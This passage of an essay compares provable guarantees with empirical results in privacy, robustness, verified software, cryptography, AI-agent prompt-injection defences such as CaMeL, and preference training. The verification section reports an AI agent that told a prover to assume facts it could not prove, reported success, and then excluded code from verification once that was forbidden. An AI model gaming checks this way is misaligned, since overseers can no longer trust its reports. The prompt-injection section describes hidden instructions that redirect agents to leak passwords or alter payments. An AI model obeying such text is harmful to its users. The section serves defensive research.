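Protection against larger changes requires more noise, which also makes ordinary photographs harder to recognise.

These results date from 2019. We can't compare the 49% directly with the 47% for adversarial training, because the images and the measures of distance were different. The 47% is also a ceiling that a better attack could lower, while the 49% is a floor for changes within the radius. No future attack can lower that floor unless the proof or the program contains a mistake or the sample was unlucky.

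However, the certificate covers very little of what an attacker might do. If an attacker changes every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph by 8 steps, people would hardly notice, but the distance is about 12, nearly twenty times the radius in the example above. The certificate also doesn't apply if the attacker rotates the object or takes a new photograph of it. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a classifier that already mistakes a cat for a lorry can have a certificate for that mistake.

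These limits come from the specification, so a better proof would not remove them. "A small change in colour values" is easy to define but only loosely related to what people care about, which is that the classifier should label images as they would. For a chatbot, it is unclear even what counts as a small change, because adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a request.

### Privacy for the most exposed records

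A model can memorise parts of its training data. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a certain illness, an attacker who can tell that a woman's record was in the data has learned her diagnosis. Differential privacy limits what he can learn by requiring that a model trained with her record be hard to distinguish from one trained without it. The parameter ε sets how hard. Apart from a small correction,

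true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate

The true positive rate is the chance that the attacker says her record was used when it was, and the false positive rate is the chance that he says so when it was not. With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, his true positive rate is at most 0.27%. With ε = 8, the limit is 298%, which rules nothing out because no probability can exceed 100%. The limit applies to any record and any attack.

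The standard way to achieve this is DP-SGD. At each training step, it caps how much any one record can change the model and then adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so researchers have invented heuristic defences that they hoped would protect privacy with less loss of accuracy.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, showed that the usual tests of these defences measured the wrong thing, because they averaged over all the records in a data set, which can hide the exposure of a few. A hospital that published one patient's name and protected the other 49,999 perfectly would do very well on such a test, although that patient would have no privacy. Real models show a milder version of this problem. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attack on an ordinary image classifier identified about 4% of the training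 images overall, but identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time.

They then tested five heuristic defences on images chosen to be about as exposed as the worst cases in real data. The attacks succeeded between two and more than fifty times as often as the usual tests had suggested. They identified 72% of the exposed images under one defence that had looked like one of the safest because it trains its final model only on artificial images.

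Another of the five, SELENA, had a partial proof. It trains several models on different parts of the data, and a final model learns about each record only from models that never saw that record. Its inventors proved that this reveals nothing about a record if someone queries the models only about that record. The proof was correct, but it left out interactions between records. The final model also learns from similar records, and a near-copy can pass on information about the original. When the data contained near-copies, the attack identified 53% of the exposed images.

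To make DP-SGD about as accurate as the heuristic defences, Aerni and colleagues had to reduce the noise so much that ε was above 3,000 in one setting and above 100 million in the other. Even at ε = 3,000, the factor e^ε has more than 1,300 digits, so the guarantee excluded nothing. DP-SGD still protected the exposed images better than the heuristic defences did. In the first setting, the best heuristic defence leaked ten times as much and was slightly less accurate. In the second, the heuristic defences of similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much.

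This result is probably due to the cap on each record's influence, which is useful even with too little noise for a meaningful proof. The guarantee itself was vacuous, so it can't explain the result. The inventors of differential privacy had to consider what could go wrong for the worst-off record, and their method deals with that record directly. The heuristic defences mostly dealt with symptoms of memorisation, such as overconfident answers.

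This is some of the clearest evidence that a method derived from theory can be more reliable against an adversary than heuristic ones. But it comes from one image data set, and two of the heuristic defences were slightly more accurate than DP-SGD at its most accurate setting. When Aerni and colleagues pushed DP-SGD to about 92% accuracy, it no longer gave reasonable privacy either. They also designed attacks specifically for two of the heuristic defences but knew of none for DP-SGD, though someone may still find one.

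### A correct proof and a faulty program

When ε is small enough to give meaningful protection, users also need to know that the software achieves it. In 2022 one research group released a training program with a stated ε of 0.21, which is very strong protection. Its model recognised 98.9% of handwritten digits, a far better combination of privacy and accuracy than any earlier result.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues tested this in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022). They used the program to train 100,000 models on the usual data and another 100,000 on the same data plus one mislabelled image. Their test for the extra image was positive for 4,922 of the models trained with it and 174 of those trained without it, a ratio of about 28. An ε of 0.21 allows a ratio of only e^0.21, or about 1.23. Even with a very generous allowance for chance, the true ε had to be above 2.79.

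The cause was an error in the code. The program added 4,096 times too little noise, a factor equal to the number of images in each training batch. The developers accepted the finding and began correcting the noise. With the right amount, the model was significantly less accurate, so the bug had produced part of the apparent breakthrough. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two very similar errors in other privacy software.

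The program differed from the algorithm that the proof described. Verified software and cryptography have failed in the same way. According to *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025), bugs in the mathematical analyses and the deployed systems have increased interest in audits. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes that developers look inside the software as they test it, because an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs struggles with programs that chain many different components.

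An audit can't prove that a program is private, since a failed attack may just be a weak one. But this error was easy to establish. The stated ε set a limit on how well any attack could do, so one attack that did better was enough to refute it. The auditors estimated that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the stated ε with 99% confidence. A new attack can't refute a heuristic defence as decisively if its inventors claim only that it resisted the attacks they tried.

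### Separating instructions from data in AI agents

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent reading it will follow them as if they came from its user. Developers train models to ignore these instructions and add filters that try to remove them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) concludes that such defences are not a robust boundary, because current language models can't reliably separate instructions from data in the same text. It recommends enforcing the boundary with software outside the model.

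CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a leading design of this kind. Suppose a user asks her agent to pay the plumber's invoice in her email. A planning model receives the request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. A second model reads the email and extracts the two values, but it cannot use tools such as the payment system. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each sensitive action, the software checks these labels against a security policy.

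If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's passwords, the program has no step that forwards them, and the second model can't add one. CaMeL's main guarantee, called control-flow integrity, is that untrusted text can affect the values in the program, or which of its branches runs, but can't add new actions. This holds even if neither model detects the attack.

An attacker could still replace the plumber's account number with his own. The security policy can prevent this by blocking any payment to an account number that came from an email, but that would also block payments to the real plumber. Blocking legitimate actions in this way is the main reason CaMeL completes fewer tasks with its policies switched on.

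*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested CaMeL with the policies on and off, using 16 banking tasks run three times with each of two models. With the policies off, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other. With them on, it completed 37.5% with both. In the runs that included an attack and finished, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded with the policies off and none of 588 with them on. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that on a typical task CaMeL required a model to process 2.8 times as much text and generate 2.7 times as much.

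CaMeL's designers did not prove that its labels are always right, and Garby and colleagues found cases where they are wrong. For example, a program can reveal a secret through a step it skips, because CaMeL updates labels only for the steps that run. Garby's team therefore designed a small programming language for agents, with a machine-checked proof that its labels track every flow of information. With all its checks on, an agent they built in this language completed 65% to 75% of the same banking tasks, depending on the model.

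That agent resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file. To complete such tasks, the agent is allowed to declare in its plan, before reading anything, that it will trust a particular source. When Garby and colleagues removed this permission, the agent blocked the attack but completed fewer tasks. Whether the agent should trust the file depends on what the user wants, so it can't be determined from a label.

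A guarantee for one agent can also fail when developers connect several. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which one agent gives tasks to others, each protected by CaMeL. Suppose the first agent summarises a database and asks a second to send the summary to a colleague. The second agent treats the whole message as its user's instructions, including anything an attacker hid in the database. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any such system with at least two agents and one untrusted source breaks the guarantee for some requests. Their solution is to send instructions and data between agents separately.

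They tested this with five models and 949 attacked tasks for each. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | CaMeL with separate channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

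GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, which by the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 0.3% for attacks like those in the benchmark. This does not show that training alone solves the problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against generalising further, because some attacks succeeded against every leading model in a large test where attackers adapted to their targets. Image defences also seemed effective until someone designed an attack specifically for them.

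The restrictions seem to hurt more capable models less. In a separate test without attacks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Adding the separate channels lowered the share for those two models by less than one further point.

The defence reduces performance more for agents that operate a computer through screenshots and clicks. The planning model has no access to the screen, so it has to write a branch in advance for everything that might appear there. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, built such an agent, which kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The guarantee also protects against less. A misleading web page can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the agent follow the wrong branch and, for example,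 click on a malicious advertisement. A policy can't easily forbid this, because a click may do anything from closing a window to deleting a file. Foerster and colleagues expect any defence against such deception to be probabilistic.

Part of the difficulty is defining a secure agent. Under the traditional definition, noninterference, untrusted text cannot influence what the agent does, but an agent that pays invoices has to act on their contents. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes comparing the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and checks but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if it leaks only what the imaginary one would also leak. Dongol used a proof checker to prove that some agent designs meet this definition and others do not. Developers still have to decide whether the leaks common to both agents are acceptable.

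## Where proofs held and failed in software and cryptography

Proofs about AI agents have a record of only a few years. Programmers have relied on verified software since the 2000s, and cryptographers have used security proofs since the late 1970s. RESI, which calls for AI safety to follow cryptography's example, notes that inventions such as digital signatures have withstood decades of attack.

### Bugs around the proof

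A compiler translates code that people can read into instructions for a processor. Its errors are hard to spot because the programmer's own code may be correct. Xavier Leroy and colleagues built CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves like the original.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers. They wrote a tool, Csmith, that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the results. If two translations print 5 and a third prints 7, the third compiler is probably wrong. In three years they found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes mistranslated a valid program without warning. One version of the popular compiler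 GCC produced code that treated 1 as greater than 255.

CompCert had bugs too, but only outside the proof. Some were in the front end, which reads the C code before the verified stages begin. Another arose because the formal description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle stages of all the other compilers they tested, but found none in CompCert's. By early 2011, a development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they could find no mistranslations, after spending about six years of processor time on the search.

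The bugs within CompCert itself were all in the unproved parts, which is strong evidence that the proof prevented errors. CompCert does less to speed up programs than GCC does, so it has fewer chances to go wrong, but that doesn't explain why the proved parts had no bugs while the unproved parts did.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found a similar pattern in three research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several servers. They found 16 bugs:

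| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |
| Specification | 2 | It did not require the system to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | An incorrect program could pass if something interrupted the check |
| Unverified code linking the system to its network and disks | 11 | A client could hide an extra command inside a request |

One system's proof assumed that the network delivered every message exactly once. The unverified code used a network protocol that can lose or repeat messages, so a repeated old update could overwrite a newer one. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for errors in the verified protocols. Mature unverified systems have many protocol errors.

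In a message to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is between verified systems and systems whose developers had the same resources but used another technique. He is right that the study doesn't show verification to be the best use of a budget, but it does show where to look for the remaining bugs. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool for the code around the proof, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

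Both testing and proof were used to check seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and devices. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that its 8,700 lines of C met their specification. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and the work on the proof found another 144. But the proof took about 20 person-years, far more effort than the testing.

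In 2015 DARPA, the US military's research agency, had professional hackers attack an unmanned helicopter that ran seL4. They started with control of one part of its computer system and could not break into the rest. But in 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw that let ordinary programs read a kernel's memory on many Intel processors. seL4's developers had to add a defence for those processors, because the proof relied on the hardware keeping the kernel's memory private.

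### Verified code written by AI

AI has made such proofs much less work to produce. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software and prove properties of it. An automatic prover accepted all 49,280 required proof steps. For one encryption scheme, about six hours of supervision replaced roughly six weeks of work by a junior developer. For most of the software, though, the agents proved only that it would not fail in ways such as reading outside its own memory, not that it computed the right results.

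In one program, an agent swapped two inputs when calculating the keys for a secure connection. Every proof step passed and the connection opened, but the first encrypted message failed when the program exchanged data with independently written software. Nobody had specified the order of the inputs, so the proof didn't cover it.

An agent also told the prover to assume facts it couldn't prove, then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent began excluding code from verification instead.

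Other studies of AI-written code also found that specifications were the weak point. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real programming problems. About a quarter of its solutions that passed every test were still wrong for some input. When given a correct formal specification, the model solved 95.1% of the problems, up from 85.0% without one. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit.

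A proof attempt can expose a bad specification, but often doesn't. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports 14 specification errors in 300 problems. Nine of these were caught only by human reviewers, after a proof checker had accepted proofs of the wrong statements. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an agent based on Claude proved programs correct against 34 of 81 flawed specifications. It succeeded on 13 of the 17 that were too weak, but on only 21 of the other 64. This is expected, because a specification that requires less is easier to satisfy.

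### How a security reduction works

Until the 1970s, cryptographers mostly trusted a cipher because nobody had broken it yet. When a cipher was broken, they patched it or invented another. In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, Barak says he often compares this period to alchemy when he teaches.

The cycle continued for some newer schemes. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one inspired by the problem of choosing objects that exactly fill a knapsack, which is very hard in general. Adi Shamir broke it in 1982. Merkle offered $1,000 to anyone who could break a strengthened version, and Ernest Brickell won the money in 1984. The scheme used only special cases of the knapsack problem, which nobody had proved were hard.

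A security reduction proves that anyone who could break a cryptographic scheme could also solve a problem that experts believe is hard. Michael Rabin published an early example in 1979. In his scheme, the public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message, the sender writes it as a number, squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by n.

If someone built a machine that breaks this scheme by finding square roots of such remainders, we could use it to factor n. If n is 77, we might pick 10 at random. Its square, 100, leaves a remainder of 23, so we give the machine 23. It might return 45, because 45² = 2,025 also leaves 23. The difference between the roots, 45 − 10 = 35, shares the factor 7 with 77, so 77 = 7 × 11.

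The machine has no information about which root we started from, so this works about half the time, and we can try again if it fails. Nobody knows how to factor an n with hundreds of digits on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. If factoring is that hard, no such machine can exist.

The proof assumes that the attacker can't get messages decrypted. If he can send messages of his choice to a device that decrypts them, he can use that device as the machine in the proof and find the secret primes. The same reduction that proves the scheme secure against an attacker without such a device therefore gives an attacker with one a way to break it. Cryptographers now usually require encryption to withstand this stronger attacker.

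### Errors in published proofs

In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proposed OAEP, which mixes a message with random data before encrypting it. Cryptographers believed their proof showed that OAEP was secure against the stronger attacker with any encryption function of a certain type, and standards bodies adopted OAEP. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof and showed that no argument of the usual kind could close it for every such function. Eiichiro Fujisaki and colleagues soon proved that OAEP is secure with RSA, the function people used in practice, though with a weaker guarantee.

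James Manger found a different weakness in the same year. If a program revealed which of two errors had occurred during decryption, an attacker could recover a message with about a thousand well-chosen queries. The proofs didn't cover this attack because they assumed an attacker learned only that decryption had failed.

Rogaway published another scheme, OCB2, with a security proof in 2004, and it became part of an international standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that an attacker could forge messages with almost no effort. The proof had overlooked a case in how the scheme's parts interact.

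### The dispute over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes used OAEP as an example in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first circulated in 2004. They thought the phrase "provable security" encouraged false confidence, because a reduction proves only a conditional statement about an idealised scheme.

They also complained that designers often ignored how much a reduction loses. Suppose the best known method for a hard problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, and the reduction turns any attack on the scheme into a solution that takes 2⁶⁰ times as long as the attack. The proof then rules out only attacks of fewer than 2⁶⁸ steps, which a well-funded attacker might manage. Designers could use larger keys to make up for the loss, but they usually chose key sizes as if there were no loss. In 2016 Koblitz, Menezes and two colleagues argued that the loss in a central proof for lattice cryptography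 was so large that the proof guaranteed nothing at practical sizes.

Oded Goldreich, one of the founders of the theory, replied in 2006 that Koblitz and Menezes misunderstood it and were undermining rigorous analysis. Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell defend proofs in their textbook by arguing that the alternative, intuition, has a very poor record in cryptography. They accept that people can break a scheme despite a correct proof, but then either the definition of security or the assumption must have been wrong, so researchers know what to examine.

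Koblitz and Menezes were right that users need to check the numbers, and Katz and Lindell's reply doesn't help someone whose guarantee is vacuous. Neither side counted how often schemes with and without proofs fail. AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, has done very well without a reduction. Confidence in it rests on its designers' arguments that it resists known attacks and on more than 25 years of failed attempts to break it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported a better attack on a version of AES, but one with fewer rounds of scrambling than people use.

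### Assumptions that fell

SIKE was a cryptographic scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Its security depended on how hard it is to find a certain map between two elliptic curves, given some extra information that SIKE made public. Researchers had studied this problem since 2011, and in July 2022 the US standards agency, NIST, kept SIKE as a candidate for further study. Less than a month later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used the extra information and a theorem from 1997 to recover a secret key in about an hour on one processor core. The proof that breaking SIKE was at least as hard as solving the problem was still correct, but their attack showed that the problem was not hard.

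AI systems have begun to find such weaknesses. Anthropic also announced that Claude Mythos Preview had developed an attack on HAWK, a candidate digital signature scheme. The model took about 60 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the estimated work to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack.

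HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review. Its designers learned of the attack in June and withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the public announcement in July, according to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum. HAWK was still a candidate, so nobody had to replace it in a working product.

### The November 2026 lattice results

Several of NIST's new standards use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In a typical scheme, the secret is a list of numbers and the public key is a set of equations about them, such as 3a + 5b ≈ 12, each with a small random error. School algebra would recover the secret if the equations were exact, but nobody knows a fast way to recover it when they contain errors and hundreds of unknowns.

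With 256 unknowns and 256 equations, an unstructured scheme needs 65,536 coefficients. A structured scheme can derive each equation's coefficients from the previous equation's by shifting them one place and changing a sign, so it needs only 256, but an attacker might exploit the pattern. Even before the November results, Daniel J. Bernstein argued on his cr.yp.to blog (2026) that a well-known proof for structured schemes gave them little support. The proof assumes that problems on a class of lattices called ideal lattices are hard, and Bernstein thought no expert would now recommend relying on that assumption.

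On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a new panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, gives the running time as roughly

n^(poly(k) × log n)

where n is the size of each structured block, k is the number of blocks in each dimension and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed k, this is "quasi-polynomial", which grows far more slowly than an exponential. The formulas below have the same value at n = 256 and show the difference in growth, but they are not estimates for real systems.

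| Block size n | Exponential growth, 2^(n/4) | Quasi-polynomial growth, n^(log₂ n) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2⁶⁴ |
| 512 | 2¹²⁸ | 2⁸¹ |
| 1,024 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹⁰⁰ |

The main standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, keep n at 256 and gain strength by increasing k. The number of operations the attack needs rises very steeply with k. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer, though still too many to be practical. The panel expects researchers to improve the new algorithm but doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten systems in use.

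Anthropic's three other papers supported lattice cryptography. Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that they strengthened confidence in the slower, unstructured alternative. Anthropic also said it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack of any kind that runs on ordinary computers. CIRG called this meaningful evidence for the unstructured systems. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard Anthropic looked for attacks, and CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried and how much effort they put into each system.

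NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to move to them faster. Delay would leave people relying on older systems that a quantum computer could break with far less work. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recalled asking in 2022 why the standards didn't use unstructured lattices and accept larger keys, and said he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. Before the paper was out, he wrote that the structured problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. He later added that the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the computation needed for larger k, as *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) reports.

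None of this refuted a security reduction. A theorem of the form "if this problem is hard, the scheme is secure" stays true even if the problem turns out to be easy. But people use the scheme because they believe the problem is hard, and that belief rests mainly on failed attempts to solve it. A reduction lets people rely on the hardness of one precisely stated problem, which anyone can attack, instead of trusting many schemes separately. Experts can then concentrate their effort on that problem, but if it turns out to be easy, every scheme that relies on it may fail at once. One such scheme, ML-KEM, protects connections in most web browsers and messages in Signal and iMessage, according to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

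To limit the damage, CIRG recommends the highest security level that each application can support, systems whose parts engineers can replace quickly, and hybrids that combine schemes based on different mathematics. In a well-designed hybrid, an attacker has to break both schemes. If each scheme independently has a 10% chance of being broken within ten years, the hybrid has a 1% chance. NIST has already chosen HQC, which doesn't use lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM.

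These precautions have become more urgent as AI speeds up the search for attacks. On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Engineers can replace a weakened scheme, but an attacker who has recorded messages encrypted with it can still read them once he can break it.

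## Whether theory-derived alignment training works better on current models

Developers usually can't define good chatbot behaviour as precisely as cryptographers can define what an attacker must not be able to do, so they ask people to compare answers and train the model on the comparisons. RLHF was still the dominant way of doing this in June 2026, according to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026). RLHF is based on an explicit theory of preference, and researchers have derived several newer methods from that theory, so we can check whether the derivations led to better training.

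### How RLHF turns preferences into training

RLHF begins with a model that can already answer questions fairly well. This starting model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, which is closely related to chess ratings, assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

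If the scores are equal, people choose A half the time. If A leads by 1 point, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it leads by 3 points, they choose it 95% of the time.

Nobody knows the scores, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to estimate them. They adjust it until the formula gives a high probability to the choices that people made. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning method, often PPO, which developed from TRPO, changes the language model to

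maximise: average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a question, y is an answer, π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model. KL measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers π gives. If each of those answers is ten times as probable under π as under π_ref, KL is ln 10, or about 2.3. With β at 0.1, this lowers the reward by 0.23 points.

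The penalty is there because the reward model has learned only from answers like those of the starting model, so it may give a high score to a very different answer that people would dislike. If training pushes too hard towards high scores, the answers get worse while the scores continue to rise. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it can produce flattery or needlessly long answers.

### Deriving DPO

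*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can pursue the RLHF objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its method, DPO, follows from that objective in four steps.

1. For any reward, the model that maximises the objective is

   π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

   where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, we can use this formula to rewrite the objective as β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). KL is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so no other model does better.

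2. Nobody can calculate Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

   r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

3. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:

   P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π*(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π*(B)/π_ref(B)))

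4. Everything on the right is now a probability that a language model can calculate. Developers train the model directly to make this formula give a high probability to each recorded choice.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which the starting model gives equally often. A scores 1, B scores 0, and β is 0.5. The first formula makes A e², or about 7.4, times as probable as B, so the ideal model gives A 88% of the time. Putting 88% and 12% into the third formula gives σ(1), or 73%, which is how often people should prefer an answer that scores one point higher.

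In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising and holding a conversation, and it was much simpler to run. But developers needed more than the derivation. The paper appeared in May 2023, and Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF that it took people until about the autumn to find the right data and settings.

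### When everyone prefers the same answer

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) found a weakness in the theory. If people always prefer A to B, the Bradley-Terry formula has to give a 100% probability that A is preferred, which is possible only if A's score is infinitely higher than B's. The ideal model then never gives B, however large β is, so the penalty no longer restrains it.

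This can happen even if people disagree. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. If three people compare the answers, there is a 51% chance that all three choose A. With only one comparison, the data always look unanimous. Separating the two answers further therefore keeps lowering DPO's loss for as long as training lasts. With β at 0.1, for example, a model that fits a 99% preference has to change the odds between A and B by a factor of about 10²⁰.

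In theory, ordinary RLHF has the same problem, but in practice the reward model never fits the data perfectly, so A's reward advantage stays finite and the penalty still works. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this imperfection is crucial to keeping the trained model close to the starting one. DPO's derivation removed the reward model as an unnecessary step, which also removed this protection.

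Their alternative, IPO, is based on how often people prefer an answer, which can't exceed 100%, instead of on a score that can grow without limit. For each recorded choice it minimises

(h − 1/(2β))²

where h is the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the odds between the preferred answer and the other. With β at 0.1, the target for h is 5, so IPO aims to change the odds by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and has no reason to go further.

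IPO's objective provably has a single best solution, and IPO avoided DPO's failure on small artificial problems. But *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls only the ratio between two answers' probabilities. Suppose answers A and B each start at 10%. If A falls to 0.1% and B to 0.0007%, the ratio has changed by about the factor IPO aims for, but the model now almost always gives some other answer that nobody compared.

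### Head-to-head tests of DPO and PPO

DPO can fail in the same way. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers. The starting model gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third, and people prefer the first to the second. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time fits this comparison perfectly, so DPO may produce it. The penalty in PPO rules it out, because PPO applies the penalty to the answers the model writes during training.

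They then compared the methods on real models. The table also includes iterative DPO, which repeats three steps several times: the model writes new answers, a reward model compares them, and DPO trains the model on the results.

| Test | Before preference training | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
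| Helpfulness score of the same model | −2.1 | −2.9 | −3.0 | +1.7 |
| Programming contest problems solved, Code Llama with 34 billion parameters | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

Extra training on safe answers and careful filtering of the comparisons raised DPO's score from 55.4% to 95.8%. Iterative DPO made the model as safe as PPO did, but it requires a reward model and newly generated answers, which DPO's derivation had made unnecessary.

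PPO also needed a lot of practical adjustment. On introductory programming problems, a plain version lowered the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. The rate rose to 44.4% after Xu and colleagues rescaled the training signal, used much larger batches and let the reference model change slowly during training. Letting the reference model change departs from the original objective, which penalises movement away from a fixed starting model.

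Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller difference. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with each method on five sets of comparisons and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO averaged 0.7 points higher than DPO. It scored higher on coding (by 2.9 points) and safety (by 2.3) but lower on truthfulness (by 2.5).

The choice of data mattered far more. When Ivison and colleagues used DPO with 14 data sets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. One set came from volunteers who compared chatbots on a public website. Training on it lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, apparently because the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. No derivation from the Bradley-Terry model can prevent this, since the language model was learning the preferences it was given.

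Researchers have since invented dozens of variants of DPO. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 of them, using the same code, data and starting model and training each five times. None was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons. The ranking also changed with the size of the model, as these success rates on school mathematics problems show:

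| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Imitating correct solutions | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

IPO did better than DPO on the smaller model and worse on the larger one, so correcting the flaw in the theory brought no consistent benefit. SimPO, which drops the comparison with the starting model, was the worst method on the smaller model and the best on the larger one. On harder mathematics problems, the gap between the best and worst of five methods was only about half a point.

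This resembles the result for GANs, where most variants did no better than the original under equal conditions. However, Li measured mathematical accuracy, which has little to do with whether a model is honest or safe. Five runs per method can also miss a moderate improvement. One variant scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction. IPO was designed to prevent damage from excessive training, and a short training run may not cause that damage.

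### Proofs against over-optimisation

Other researchers have addressed over-optimisation directly, using methods that come with a proof. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the usual KL penalty is too weak, because it lets a small error in the reward cause a very large change in the model.

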